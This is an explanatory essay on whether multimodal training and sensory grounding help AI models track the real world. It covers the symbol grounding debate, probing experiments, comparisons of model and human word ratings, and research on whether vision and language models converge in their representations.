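# Multimodal Training and Sensory Grounding as a Route to AI Models That Track the Real World

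## What would it mean for an AI model to track the real world?

Multimodal training means training one AI model on several kinds of data, such as text, images and recorded sound. Sensory grounding is a link, made through perceptual data such as images and sound, between a model's words or internal states and the things they are about. Together they suggest a route to safer AI, based on the argument that models trained on images, sound, text and perhaps recorded sensor readings will be right about more of the world. This would matter most for AI systems that help build their own successors, because such systems need evidence from outside their own output to reveal their errors.

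Almost any current language model can describe what usually happens when somebody knocks a glass off a kitchen table. The glass falls, hits the floor and shatters, and someone fetches a broom. But how likely a particular glass is to break when it falls from a low table onto a cork floor depends on the thickness of the glass, the height of the drop, the angle at which it lands and how much the cork gives. A model that only reproduces the usual story will predict that this glass shatters, and it will be wrong whenever the glass bounces.

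### What a model learns to predict

A language model starts out as a very large set of adjustable numbers. Developers cut text into short pieces called tokens (a word, or part of one) and have the model assign a probability to every token that could come next. Training then adjusts the numbers so that the tokens that did come next get a higher probability. The penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it:

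−log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The penalty is about 0.69 when the model gave the right token a probability of one half, and about 4.6 when the probability was one in a hundred. Training lowers the average penalty.

That average measures how well the model fits text. After "the glass fell off the table and", a model scores well by predicting "shattered" if that is what people usually write, regardless of how often real glasses survive the fall. Developers can train a video model in a similar way, with frames in place of words, but the model then has to fit footage.

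A model's training distribution is the mix of examples it learns from, meaning which subjects, places and habits of speech appear and how often. A low average penalty is good evidence that the model will do well on new examples from the same mix. If the training data covered only kitchens, a low penalty is much weaker evidence that the model will do well in a laboratory with quartz beakers.

A modality is a kind of data, such as text, images, sound, video or sensor readings. A domain is a range of situations or subject matter in which a model can be right or wrong, such as kitchen breakages or tenancy law. A written recipe and a cooking video share a domain but differ in modality. A developer can decide to add a modality, but someone has to measure whether a model is accurate in a wider range of domains. Domains don't have to be physical. According to the newspaper Mint, Yann LeCun, formerly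 Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks a focus on real spaces is a distraction because many AI systems will have to navigate HR systems and legal documents.

The model encodes each input as a list of numbers, called a representation. If a photograph of a tumbler and the word "tumbler" have similar representations, the later stages of the model can treat them alike.

### Three tests

A model tracks the world if it passes three separate tests: its predictions stay accurate when conditions change, they stay accurate when someone intervenes, and its confidence matches its accuracy in both cases.

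Accuracy is the simplest: do the glasses that the model expects to break in fact break?

Statisticians call a model calibrated when its confidence matches how often events happen. About 70 percent of the events it gives a 70 percent probability should happen, and the same should hold for every other probability. In symbols, P(event | forecast = p) = p. A calibrated model can still be nearly useless. If 60 percent of the things that fall off tables break, a model that always answers "60 percent" is perfectly calibrated, even though it gives a wine glass and a plastic beaker the same chance of breaking.

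The hardest test is whether a model stays accurate when the setting changes or someone intervenes. Suppose a model learns from video shot in a few hundred homes, where thin mats lie under the tables of families with small children, who drink from plastic cups. Objects that fall onto a mat break 5 percent of the time, and objects that fall onto bare floor break 60 percent of the time. The model learns both figures and does well on new footage from the same homes. Then somebody rolls out a mat in a flat without children. The mat is too thin to cushion anything, so a falling glass still breaks 60 percent of the time, but the model predicts 5 percent. Statisticians distinguish P(break | mat), the chance of a breakage where a mat happens to lie, from P(break | do(mat)), the chance after someone has put one there. The model used the first in place of the second, and nothing in the original footage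 would have exposed the error.

*CivWorldBench* (2026) illustrates what it takes to run such tests properly. The benchmark tests language models on simulated worlds, each with a map, a ruleset and several agents. A model gets written reports of events up to some moment, with a description of what each agent is currently trying to do. It then forecasts quantities, forecasts events, infers hidden traits of the agents or settings of the world, and predicts what would follow if someone edited the state of the world at that moment. It gives each quantity forecast as five quantiles (values that the true figure should fall below with a stated probability). The researchers get the right answers for the edits by rerunning the simulation with the edit in place. They also try placebo edits, which are negligible or unrelated to the mechanism in question, to see whether the forecast moves when it should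 not.

Events in a real kitchen can't be rerun. Even in a simulator, comparing an edited rerun with the original run takes care, because the rerun may use the engine's random numbers differently. The two runs can then drift apart for reasons unrelated to the edit.

The benchmark compares a model with two standards. One is an expert that works from the same reports but has more knowledge and computation. The other is the best performance possible with complete information about the state of the world. A model that does worse than the expert has probably made poor use of its reports. If the expert also falls short of the best possible performance, much of that gap presumably comes from facts the reports left out. Only the error caused by those missing facts is a reason to add a new source of data, as multimodal training does.

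A model's fluent descriptions do not establish any of this. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, calls language models "wordsmiths in the dark" and, in Mint's account, compares them to a student who has only read about a foreign country. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, takes nearly the opposite view. He said in 2023 that training a large language model amounts to "learning a world model", arguing that nothing could compress so much text without picking up the principles behind it.

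Experiments can partly address this disagreement. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) postulates a world model, meaning an account of the states and rules that lie behind some body of data, then transfers a trained sequence model to new tasks and examines how it generalises. If the model has absorbed the rules, its predictions should tend towards answers that fit them, a tendency called inductive bias. Many of the models tested excelled at predicting the next token but had only a limited bias towards the postulated world model. They may have relied on coarsened representations, which treat different situations as the same. This is decent evidence that a model can predict well without having a good model of the underlying mechanism. It is weaker evidence about what such models use instead, because the method requires researchers to name a candidate beforehand.

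### World models

Kenneth Craik, a Scottish psychologist, gave an early answer to the question of what a system would need internally to pass the three tests. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), he suggested that organisms carry a "small-scale model" of the world and try out hypotheses on it before they act. A creature without one could only react, for example by flinching from pain or reaching for food.

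In AI, a world model predicts how an environment will change, often given an action. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) traces the term to the environment models of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards. Researchers valued those models because they supported planning by predicting what would follow from a given state and action. Researchers later stretched the term to cover systems that predict future video frames, in some cases without checking whether the predictions helped in choosing an action. As a result, evaluation became muddled, and researchers judged the same model by how its predictions looked in one paragraph of a paper and by how useful they were in the next.

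*World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a survey, returns to a definition based on change and action. It requires a world model to estimate how the relevant parts of the world change over time, including when a robot intervenes. An image encoder, the network that turns a picture into numbers a language model can process, doesn't meet that requirement unless some part of it models change. A model can therefore accept pictures without having a world model in this sense.

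*WorldFoundry* (2026), an open-source project that catalogues 270 model entries and 74 benchmarks, sets a stricter standard. It requires a state that persists, dynamics that respond to interventions, and observations that feed back into the state. If the glass is pushed off the table, the shards should still be there after the camera turns away and back. If a new camera angle then reveals that the glass survived, the model should revise its state. A realistic picture of shards is evidence of a world model only if it depends on such a state. After comparing different types of model, *WorldFoundry* concludes that visual fidelity, scene consistency and responsiveness to actions are not enough by themselves to establish that a system is a world model. Current evaluations seldom measure whether the effects of an intervention last or whether new observations correct the state, although both are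 close to what matters most for tracking the real world.

Researchers also disagree about what prediction is for. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) defines a physical world model as an approximation, made with finite resources, of how the physical world passes from one state to the next. It distinguishes a tradition that judges a world model by how well it simulates how the world will change and generates possible futures from one that asks whether the model's internal state is informative for control, explanation and causal intervention. The paper favors the second, treating understanding as the goal and prediction as a means to it. The three tests above assess only predictions, which are easier to check than understanding, but requiring predictions to stay accurate after an intervention covers much of what the second tradition wants.

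### The proposal as five claims

A self-improving system is an AI system whose outputs help to train, select or design its successor. It might write practice examples for the next model, or grade that model's answers. External correction is information from outside the system's own output that can show it wrong. With these two terms in place, the case for multimodal training as a safety measure comes down to five claims:

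1. Text records only part of the world.
2. Other modalities carry some of what text leaves out.
3. Training on those modalities widens the range of domains in which a model is accurate.
4. A self-improving system needs external correction.
5. A system that tracks the world better is therefore safer.

If a model writes ten thousand stories about falling glasses and every glass shatters, a successor trained on those stories will have no examples of a glass bouncing. The successor may end up more confident than the first model that falling glasses always shatter. Researchers use the term "model collapse" for the loss of accuracy or variety over repeated rounds of such training. A few hundred recordings of real falls could correct the successor's mistake.

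Each claim can be false even if the others are true. Text may cover more of the world than it seems to, since engineers write down fracture strengths and drop heights, although this leaves the symbol grounding problem, the philosophical question of how symbols come to mean anything. Text may also leave out facts that a camera misses too. Mint gives the example of a shop where fish is rotting because a freezer at the back has broken, and the camera captures neither the freezer nor the smell. A thermometer would have detected the fault, so a plan to add modalities needs to specify which ones.

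Even when recordings contain the missing facts, a model may not learn them. The model in the example of the mats had video of every fall and still learned the wrong lesson. Models may also need external correction, but that need alone wouldn't be a reason to give them cameras and microphones. A program that writes software can learn from whether the software runs, and a proof checker can reject a bad proof, both without sensory data.

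The step to safety is the most open to objection of the five. A system could forecast the world very accurately and use its forecasts to pursue aims that nobody wants, and better tracking would then make it more effective at pursuing them. The "therefore" in the last claim needs a separate argument about which harms come from mistaken beliefs and which come from bad aims.

### What leading models accept in late 2026

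Developers already do some multimodal training. Their product pages list the types of input a finished model accepts, which are not quite the same as the types of data it learned from. The pages don't show whether the extra data made the model more accurate.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's main models have the narrower range. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists text and images as inputs and text as the only output, with audio and video not supported. OpenAI's *Models* page described the previous generation, GPT-5.6, in the same terms. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists the same inputs and output for every current Claude model, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5.

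Google's models accept more kinds of input. The model card for Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) lists text, images, audio and video, and calls the model "natively multimodal". Gemini Robotics ER 2, which reasons about robots' tasks and returns text, takes the same four inputs (Google DeepMind, 2026). The newer Gemini 4 Live holds spoken conversations in real time, and Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate* also mentions a feature for developers called proactive video. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Omni accepts all four inputs too. According to The Decoder's *Qwen3.5-Omni learned to write code from spoken instructions and video*, Alibaba pretrained it on all of them together, with more than 100 million hours of audiovisual material.

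Sensor readings appear on none of these lists, but they do appear in robotics. Google's *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card* (2025) describes a model that takes text, images and numerical values for the robot's proprioception (its sense of its own position and movement), and outputs the robot's actions as numbers.

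## How much can a model learn about the world from text alone?

The more a model can learn about the world from text, the weaker the case for adding images and sound. Long before today's language models, philosophers asked whether a system exposed only to symbols could mean anything by them. Researchers can now also examine whether text-trained models internally represent the things the text describes, and compare the models' answers with people's.

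### The dictionary and the octopus

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined someone who speaks no language trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Each entry defines a word using only other Chinese words, so the learner could memorize the whole dictionary and still not know which word to use when it rains. Harnad used this example to illustrate what he called the symbol grounding problem, which is how the symbols in a system can have a meaning of their own, without someone outside the system to interpret them.

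Harnad had symbolic AI in mind, meaning programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. One example is SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd built at MIT in 1968 to move virtual blocks on command. Winograd decided what "red" and "block" stood for in the program. A language model instead learns similar representations for words that appear in similar contexts. These representations are less arbitrary than SHRDLU's symbols, but they still come entirely from text. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) argues that Harnad's problem therefore returns in a new form.

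The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller retold the problem in 2020 as a story about an octopus. Two people on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus that has never seen dry land taps the cable and learns to predict their replies so well that it can cut in and pose as one of them. Then a bear attacks the person at the other end, who has a few sticks and asks what to do with them. Bender and Koller think the octopus could not help, because a system trained only on the form of language "lacks the ability to connect its utterances to the world". *Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) describes a simpler version of the test, in which the octopus has to pick out a coconut from other objects and its skill with the word "coconut" does not help.

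The octopus fails with the coconut and the bear for different reasons. More messages won't help it recognise a coconut, because no message shows it one. It can't give advice about bears mainly because it has overheard only two people. A language model has read what thousands of hikers and park rangers have written about bears, so it can give sensible advice in words.

The argument behind both stories has three premises. A text-trained model has access only to words and the relations between them. A word's meaning depends on a link to the thing it stands for. Only perception or bodily action can supply that link. If all three are true, the model's words have no meaning except what readers give them.

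### What the replies deny

Piantadosi and Hill argue that a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts, not from a link to a thing. This view is known as conceptual role theory. Many meaningful phrases, such as "perpetual motion machine", refer to nothing. Even for "postage stamp", the link to a physical object seems to contribute little to the meaning. A country could issue stamps made of clear glass, or stamps too small to see, and they would still be stamps, because people pay for them and put them on letters to have the letters delivered. On this view, the concept of a stamp gets its meaning from its relations to concepts such as payment and delivery, and a model can learn many such relations from text. Piantadosi and Hill accept that the octopus doesn't know what a coconut looks like. But people who have never heard of H₂O also lack some knowledge about water, and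 they still mean something by "water".

They also suggest that text may hold more information than it appears to. In 1980 the physicist Norman Packard and colleagues showed that a record of a single quantity is sometimes enough to reconstruct how a whole system moves in several dimensions. One way to do this is to plot each reading together with earlier ones, as points of the form

(x(t), x(t − τ), x(t − 2τ))

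where τ is a fixed delay. This works because the quantities nobody recorded keep influencing the one that somebody did. Text is a similar record wherever the facts influence what people write. Where they don't, there is nothing to reconstruct. Hardly anyone writes about the glass that fell on a cork floor and survived.

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) argues that thinking doesn't require senses, so lacking them doesn't show that language models can't think. He describes a "pure thinker", a being that has never had senses or even mental images. Nothing obvious prevents it from judging that one plus one is two or proving that there are infinitely many primes. If it could also exchange text with people, it could learn about Barack Obama from sentences about him, much as a newspaper reader does.

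Chalmers accepts that a being without senses could not fully grasp the concept of red, or of dancing, and perhaps not spatial concepts either. Its knowledge of the physical world would be largely structural, covering which quantities exist and what laws relate them. Predicting whether a glass will break, though, depends mostly on structural knowledge and doesn't require knowing what breaking glass sounds like. Chalmers argues that a lack of senses doesn't rule out thinking in language models, but does not claim that they actually think.

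Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that a link to the world matters but deny that it has to pass through sensors. They distinguish five things that researchers call grounding and treat reference, the relation between an internal state and what it is about, as the central one. In their view, the right causal history can establish reference. Many developers tune their models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. The people judging can see the world, and if they prefer true answers, the model keeps internal states partly because those states fit the facts. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that training on images is neither necessary for reference nor enough to guarantee it. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) challenges them to explain why reference matters if, as they say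 themselves, it does not show that a model understands anything.

People can refer to the mathematician Giuseppe Peano without having met him, because they belong to a community that has used his name since he was alive. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen have argued that a language model may gain the ability to refer to things from the same community, through its writings. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that about half of the language-processing researchers surveyed in 2022 agreed that a text-only model could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

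The replies weaken the claim that text-trained models can't mean anything, but they do much less to show that such models are accurate. Someone can refer to Peano and be wrong about everything he did, and a model can likewise refer to a particular glass and still be wrong about what will happen when it falls.

### Reading facts out of a model

Ellie Pavlick, a computational linguist, has argued that researchers should examine a model's representations instead of relying on thought experiments alone. The usual tool is a probe, a small model that researchers train to predict some property from the internal representations of a larger one. The larger model stays fixed throughout. If h is its representation of an input, a linear probe estimates the property as

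ŷ = w · h + b

where w gives a weight to each number in h and b is a constant. Researchers choose w and b using some of the inputs and then test the probe on the others. The researchers behind *Words that make SENSE* (2026) used a learned map of this general kind to predict 11 human ratings from the representations of more than 34,000 English words. The ratings measure how strongly people connect each word with various senses and bodily actions.

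In 2021, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared text-trained models' representations of colour words with a standard colour space, in which the distance between two colours reflects how different they look to people. The two partly matched, more closely for warm colours than for cool ones. Roma Patel and Pavlick then found that large models could match colour words to real colours when given only a few examples. This suggests the models already represented much of how colours relate to each other and mainly lacked the connection to actual colours.

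Places and dates can be recovered even more clearly from models trained on text. In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave Llama 2 models the names of cities, landmarks, historical figures and artworks, then trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude, or a date. For places around the world, the probe on the largest model explained about 90% of the variation in the true coordinates. It did far worse on locations within New York City, and probes also did worse when the researchers left an entire region out of the probes' training data. A probe can score well by learning which country a name belongs to and where that country is, so a high overall score doesn't establish that the model has a detailed map.

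The board game Othello provides a cleaner test, because a computer can check every answer. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on about 20 million synthetic games written as lists of moves. The training data included no boards or rules, yet only about 0.01 percent of the model's top predictions were illegal moves. A probe could read the state of each square from the model's representations with an error rate as low as 1.7 percent, compared with about 26 percent for an untrained network.

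That probe was a small neural network. Linear probes got about a fifth of the squares wrong until Neel Nanda and colleagues trained them to classify pieces as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. A probe may therefore fail only because it was trained to detect the wrong feature.

A probe can succeed when the model does not use the information or has not computed it. The representation of a sentence about a blue tumbler may well contain the colour, and a probe can read it, even if no later stage of the model uses the colour for prediction. A powerful enough probe may also compute the answer itself. Given the raw list of moves, a large network could learn to work out the board position in an Othello game, which is why the comparison with an untrained network matters.

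A better test of whether a model uses a representation is to change it and see whether the output changes. Li and colleagues altered the numbers inside Othello-GPT until the probe decoded a different board, for instance one with a single disc flipped. The model's predicted moves then largely followed the rules for the altered board, with about 0.1 errors per position on average, compared with about 2.7 when they left the numbers alone. This is good evidence that Othello-GPT uses its internal board. The place and date results rest mainly on decoding, so they are weaker evidence of what the Llama models do with the information.

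Othello is also an unusually easy case, because a careful enough reader could always work out the position of every disc from the list of moves. A written account of a kitchen accident, by contrast, seldom includes enough detail to work out how thick the glass was.

### Comparing models with people's ratings

Psychologists have asked thousands of people to rate words on numerical scales, such as how strongly they experience a flower by smelling it. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (2025), Xu, Peng and colleagues asked four models the same questions. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM were trained on text alone, while GPT-4 and Gemini were also trained on images.

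The human ratings came from two large collections. For the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated 5,553 words. The study used seven of these scales, which don't ask about a particular sense or body part:

- valence (how good or bad something is)
- arousal (how exciting or calming)
- dominance (how much control a word makes people feel)
- size
- association with male or female behaviour
- concreteness
- imageability (how easy something is to picture)

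For the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated nearly 40,000 words on six senses, including the sense of the body's internal state, and on five kinds of action, such as those of the hand or foot. For the senses and actions, Xu and colleagues used the 4,442 words that appear in both collections.

Each model rated the words four times. At first, the models replied that they could not experience anything because they had no biological body, so the researchers changed the question to ask how much "human beings" experience each word. The results therefore measure how well a model predicts people's reports of their experience.

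Agreement was high on most of the seven general scales. GPT-4's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.93 with people's average ratings on both valence and concreteness, where 1 would mean an identical ordering of the words. GPT-3.5, which was trained without images, reached 0.90 on valence. Agreement on arousal and dominance was lower, between 0.62 and 0.64 for both models. It was generally lower still on the senses and actions, although GPT-4 reached 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for hand and arm actions.

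People also disagree with each other, so Xu and colleagues tested whether a model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with each other. The table shows the number of scales on which they found no credible evidence that the model agreed less.

| Model | Training data | General scales | Senses | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 of 7 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 5 |
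| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 |
| Gemini | Text and images | 3 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 |

This standard is lenient because a real difference can go undetected when there are few pairs of people to compare. The researchers had 22,730 pairs for each general scale but only 105 for each sense and 196 for each action. If anything, the smaller numbers should have made the standard easier to meet for the senses and actions, but three of the four models still failed on all of them.

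How similar two words are also depends on several ratings at once. Pasta and roses both smell strongly, but pasta is closer to noodles when taste and appearance are included. The researchers treated each word's ratings as coordinates, calculated the distance between every pair of words, and compared the models' distances with people's. OpenAI's two models did only slightly worse on the senses than on the general scales (a difference of 0.13 standard deviations) and much worse on actions (1.87). Google's two models did 2.46 standard deviations worse on the senses than on the general scales, and about equally badly on actions. The study's summary describes a decline from general scales to senses and then to actions, which fits OpenAI's models better than Google's.

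Xu and colleagues suggest that models are weak on actions because people seldom describe their bodily movements in writing, and because knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body than knowledge of colour does. People born with little or no sight, for example, can acquire colour concepts similar to those of sighted people, partly through language.

### Did the images help?

To estimate the effect of visual training, the researchers measured how closely each of the 18 scales is related to vision in people's own ratings. The correlation was 0.69 for imageability and 0.01 for taste. The models trained on images had improved most on the scales closest to vision. Closeness to vision accounted for about 70 percent of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, and about 26 percent of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM.

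This is suggestive, but there are only 18 scales and two pairs of models, and GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in much more than its images. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the developers don't disclose enough about training to isolate the cause. GPT-4 also improved on taste, which photographs don't convey. In the comparison with individual people, the gap for taste shrank from 2.79 standard deviations for GPT-3.5 to 0.05 for GPT-4. The researchers also report that DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, performs comparably to GPT-4, so better training on text may account for a good part of what looked like a benefit of images.

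*How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* (Wu, Conde and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, which accepts images as well as text. The model's ratings of how strongly people experience words through vision had a correlation of −0.08 with human ratings, the worst result among the 11 senses and actions tested. Its visual training had not taught it to rate words as people do on this measure.

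Fine-tuning on human ratings quickly raised the correlation between the model's distances and people's from 0.192 to 0.724 on English words. Fine-tuning on Dutch ratings raised it to 0.577 on the same English words, and although the Dutch ratings covered only the senses, they improved the model's ratings of actions too. A version that Wu and colleagues fine-tuned on a question-and-answer task improved much less, so part of the gain may come from the rating task itself. Either way, the model improved without any new images.

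### Tests on 2026 models

Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, tested 21 newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They focused on abstract words such as "justice", and tested both what the models produced unprompted and how they rated words.

In the rating test, the best model reached an average correlation of about 0.76 with people across 14 scales, against an estimated ceiling of 0.89 for agreement between groups of people. Larger models did better. This broadly extends the 2025 result to newer systems, though the 751 nouns and the scales were different. In a closer look at two of Google's open Gemma models, sensory ratings remained far below the human level.

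The models did much worse on the unprompted test. The researchers asked each model to list four properties or situations that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns. They sorted the answers into four categories: the senses and movement, emotions and internal states, social life, and word association. They checked whether each model drew on the same categories as people for the same words. No model's correlation with people exceeded 0.37, against an estimated human ceiling of 0.97. In a second experiment with different words and categories, the best correlation was 0.33, against a ceiling of 0.91. The models relied more heavily on word associations than people did and mentioned emotions and internal states less often. Their answers also resembled each other's much more than they resembled people's.

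The Gemma models also illustrate why decoding a feature doesn't show that a model uses it. Chlapanis and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which split a representation into many features, only a few of them active at a time. Some features tracked human ratings of a sense or an emotion more closely than the model's own answers did. For most scales, the best-matching feature had a correlation between 0.6 and 0.8 with the ratings, though picking the best from a pool of candidates probably inflates those figures. When the researchers strengthened the feature linked to social life, social properties became 14.7 percent more common in the model's lists, so the feature can affect the output, but the model evidently made too little use of it without the intervention.

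Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that larger models and more training on text are unlikely to close the gap. But GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all accept images, and they still show the gap. It's unclear how much the gap matters for tracking the world. If a model responds to "justice" with "law" where a person might mention anger, it hasn't made a mistake about courts or anger, and people's associations are a poor way to predict whether a falling glass will break.

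## Do models trained on text and on images come to represent the world in the same way?

Models trained only on text learn a lot about colours, places and board positions without ever being shown them. One explanation is that text and pictures both record the same world, so a model that learns enough from either comes to represent it in much the same way. That would weaken the case for adding senses, because photographs would teach a model little that more text would not, and developers could choose whichever data was cheapest. According to *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026), supporters of language-only training have already taken the idea as support for their approach.

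### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality", even when their training data and objectives differ. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are shadows of the world, and larger models with more varied data are supposed to recover more of the world itself. A related idea in AI safety, the natural abstraction hypothesis, is that very different learners would arrive at the same concepts.

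Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons why models might come to represent the world in the same way. First, fewer representations work for many tasks than for one. A model that only has to separate glasses from plates can use their outlines, but outlines won't help it predict weight or breakage. Second, larger models are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Third, networks tend to find simple fits to their data, and this tendency is stronger in larger networks, which should keep them from settling on different complicated fits.

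They also prove a version of the claim for an idealised world. A learner gets pairs of observations and has to tell whether they occurred close together in time. Under mild conditions, the best representation f satisfies

f(a) · f(b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ] + c

The left side is the similarity of the two representations. The fraction on the right compares how often a and b occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated, and c is a constant. If a falling glass and a crash occur together eight times as often as they would by chance, the logarithm is about 2.1. In the idealised world, every event has exactly one picture and one description, and either is enough to identify the event. The probabilities are then the same for pictures and for words, so the two models learn the same similarities. Something similar happens with colour, where a layout based on how often colours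 occur together in photographs roughly matches one based on how often colour words occur together in text.

Most descriptions don't identify a single event, though. "The glass fell off the table" fits thousands of different falls. Huh and colleagues also ask how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They accept that the proof holds only if observations lose no information, and suggest that otherwise the information shared by the two kinds of data limits how similar the models' representations can be. So the proof rules out by assumption one of the claims at issue, that text records only part of the world.

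If the hypothesis is right, Huh and colleagues expect that training on images would still improve language models, with some number of pixels helping as much as one word. But the images would then only substitute for more text, without adding facts that text couldn't supply.

### Measuring agreement

Two models' representations can be lists of different lengths, and the tenth number in one has nothing to do with the tenth number in the other. Researchers therefore compare which items each model places close together. Mutual nearest-neighbour agreement is the share of an item's k nearest neighbours that two models have in common, averaged over all n items:

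agreement = (1/n) Σᵢ |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k

where A(i) and B(i) are the sets of k items that the two models place nearest to item i.

Suppose a vision model gets five photographs and a language model gets their captions, with k = 2. The vision model groups the objects by shape, but the captions describe kitchen accidents, so the language model places brooms near broken glass and mops near spilt cups.

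| Item | Nearest two photographs | Nearest two captions | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine glass | tumbler, plastic cup | tumbler, broom | 1/2 |
| Tumbler | plastic cup, wine glass | wine glass, broom | 1/2 |
| Plastic cup | tumbler, wine glass | mop, broom | 0 |
| Broom | mop, plastic cup | tumbler, mop | 1/2 |
| Mop | broom, plastic cup | plastic cup, broom | 1 |

The average is 0.5, which is what a model would score on average by picking two of the other four items at random. In general, chance agreement is k/(n − 1).

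Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions and set k to 10, so the agreement expected by chance was just under 0.01. Language models that predicted text better tended to agree more with vision models, but agreement reached only about 0.16 out of a possible 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a sign of major differences.

### From a thousand pictures to fifteen million

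Koepke and colleagues kept the 1,024 pairs as starting points but searched for their neighbours in much larger collections. They compared DINOv2, a vision model trained on unlabelled images, with the language model OpenLLaMA. At k = 10, agreement fell from 0.135 among 1,024 pairs to 0.008 among 15 million.

A small collection inflates the agreement between models because it offers few alternatives. If it holds one wine glass and a dozen other kitchen objects, both models will list the kitchen objects as the wine glass's neighbours because nothing else is as similar. A collection of millions contains thousands of wine glasses. The vision model may then list glasses photographed from the same angle, while the language model lists captions that mention the same vineyard, so two sensible lists may have no items in common.

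Keeping k at 10 as the collection grows also makes the test stricter. Ten neighbours are about 1 percent of a collection of 1,024, so two models can agree by getting the general category right. In a collection of 15 million, ten neighbours are less than one in a million, and the models have to make the same fine distinctions to agree. When Koepke and colleagues instead kept k at 1 percent of the collection, agreement stayed stable as the collection grew.

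Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, accordingly trace the fall at least partly to the shorter distances that a fixed k covers in a larger collection. Koepke and colleagues say much the same, and their numbers are compatible with it. The fall is still informative because they also compared models of the same kind. Two vision models, or two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the enlarged collections. Their agreement at most halved, while agreement between vision and language models at k = 1 fell about fiftyfold. So models of one kind share fine structure with each other that they don't share with models of the other kind.

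Poor captions don't explain the result either. Koepke and colleagues had a Gemini model write new captions of about 500 words, and these raised agreement but didn't stop the fall. Audio and video models showed the same pattern when compared with text models, in collections of up to 100,000 items.

In *Escaping Plato's Cave*, Yoon, Yue and Kim (2025) reached a similar conclusion by changing the captions. Four measures of similarity easily separated correct captions from unrelated ones, but barely separated correct captions from those with one wrong detail, such as a blue ball in place of a red one. The researchers then trained small networks on top of the frozen models to bring out finer matches between images and captions, using the wrong captions as counterexamples.

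The trend for stronger language models to agree more with vision models has also weakened. Koepke and colleagues compared 55 language models, including recent ones, with the vision model DINOv2. On four benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, a straight line fitted to the 2024 models predicted the newer models' agreement with DINOv2 worse than guessing their average would. The old trend partly continued on two benchmarks closer to plain text prediction. All the comparisons used DINOv2, so a better vision model might change the result, although larger versions of DINOv2 did not.

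To see what the models do share, Koepke and colleagues used ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. They compared the order in which two models rank all the distances between items. After they averaged the photographs within each category, the correlation between vision and language was 0.79, against 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. Across individual photographs, agreement between vision and language was only 51 to 58 percent of the agreement between vision models, but within single categories it was 77 to 85 percent. The higher figure within categories fits poorly with the claim that the disagreement is mostly about fine detail. The neighbour counts in large collections are better evidence for that claim.

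Images could therefore add something that more text would not. This doesn't show that they would make a model more accurate, because two models can represent the same facts differently.

### What survives a correction for chance

The five-item example shows why a score needs a baseline. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the baseline also depends on model size. This effect is worst for global measures such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two models' entire tables of similarities. For unrelated representations, the CKA score grows roughly with d/n, where d is the length of the representation and n is the number of items. Researchers also tend to report the best match among all pairs of layers. Comparing a 24-layer model with a 32-layer model gives 768 pairs, any of which could score highly by chance.

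Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling the captions so that each goes with a random picture, then repeating the whole search many times. They take a threshold τ that the shuffled scores exceed only about 5 percent of the time and rescale the real score s:

corrected score = max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ))

A raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30 becomes 0.14.

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 image-text pairs from Wikipedia. CKA scores correlated with the language model's capability at 0.86 before the correction and 0.45 after it. For nearest-neighbour agreement, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

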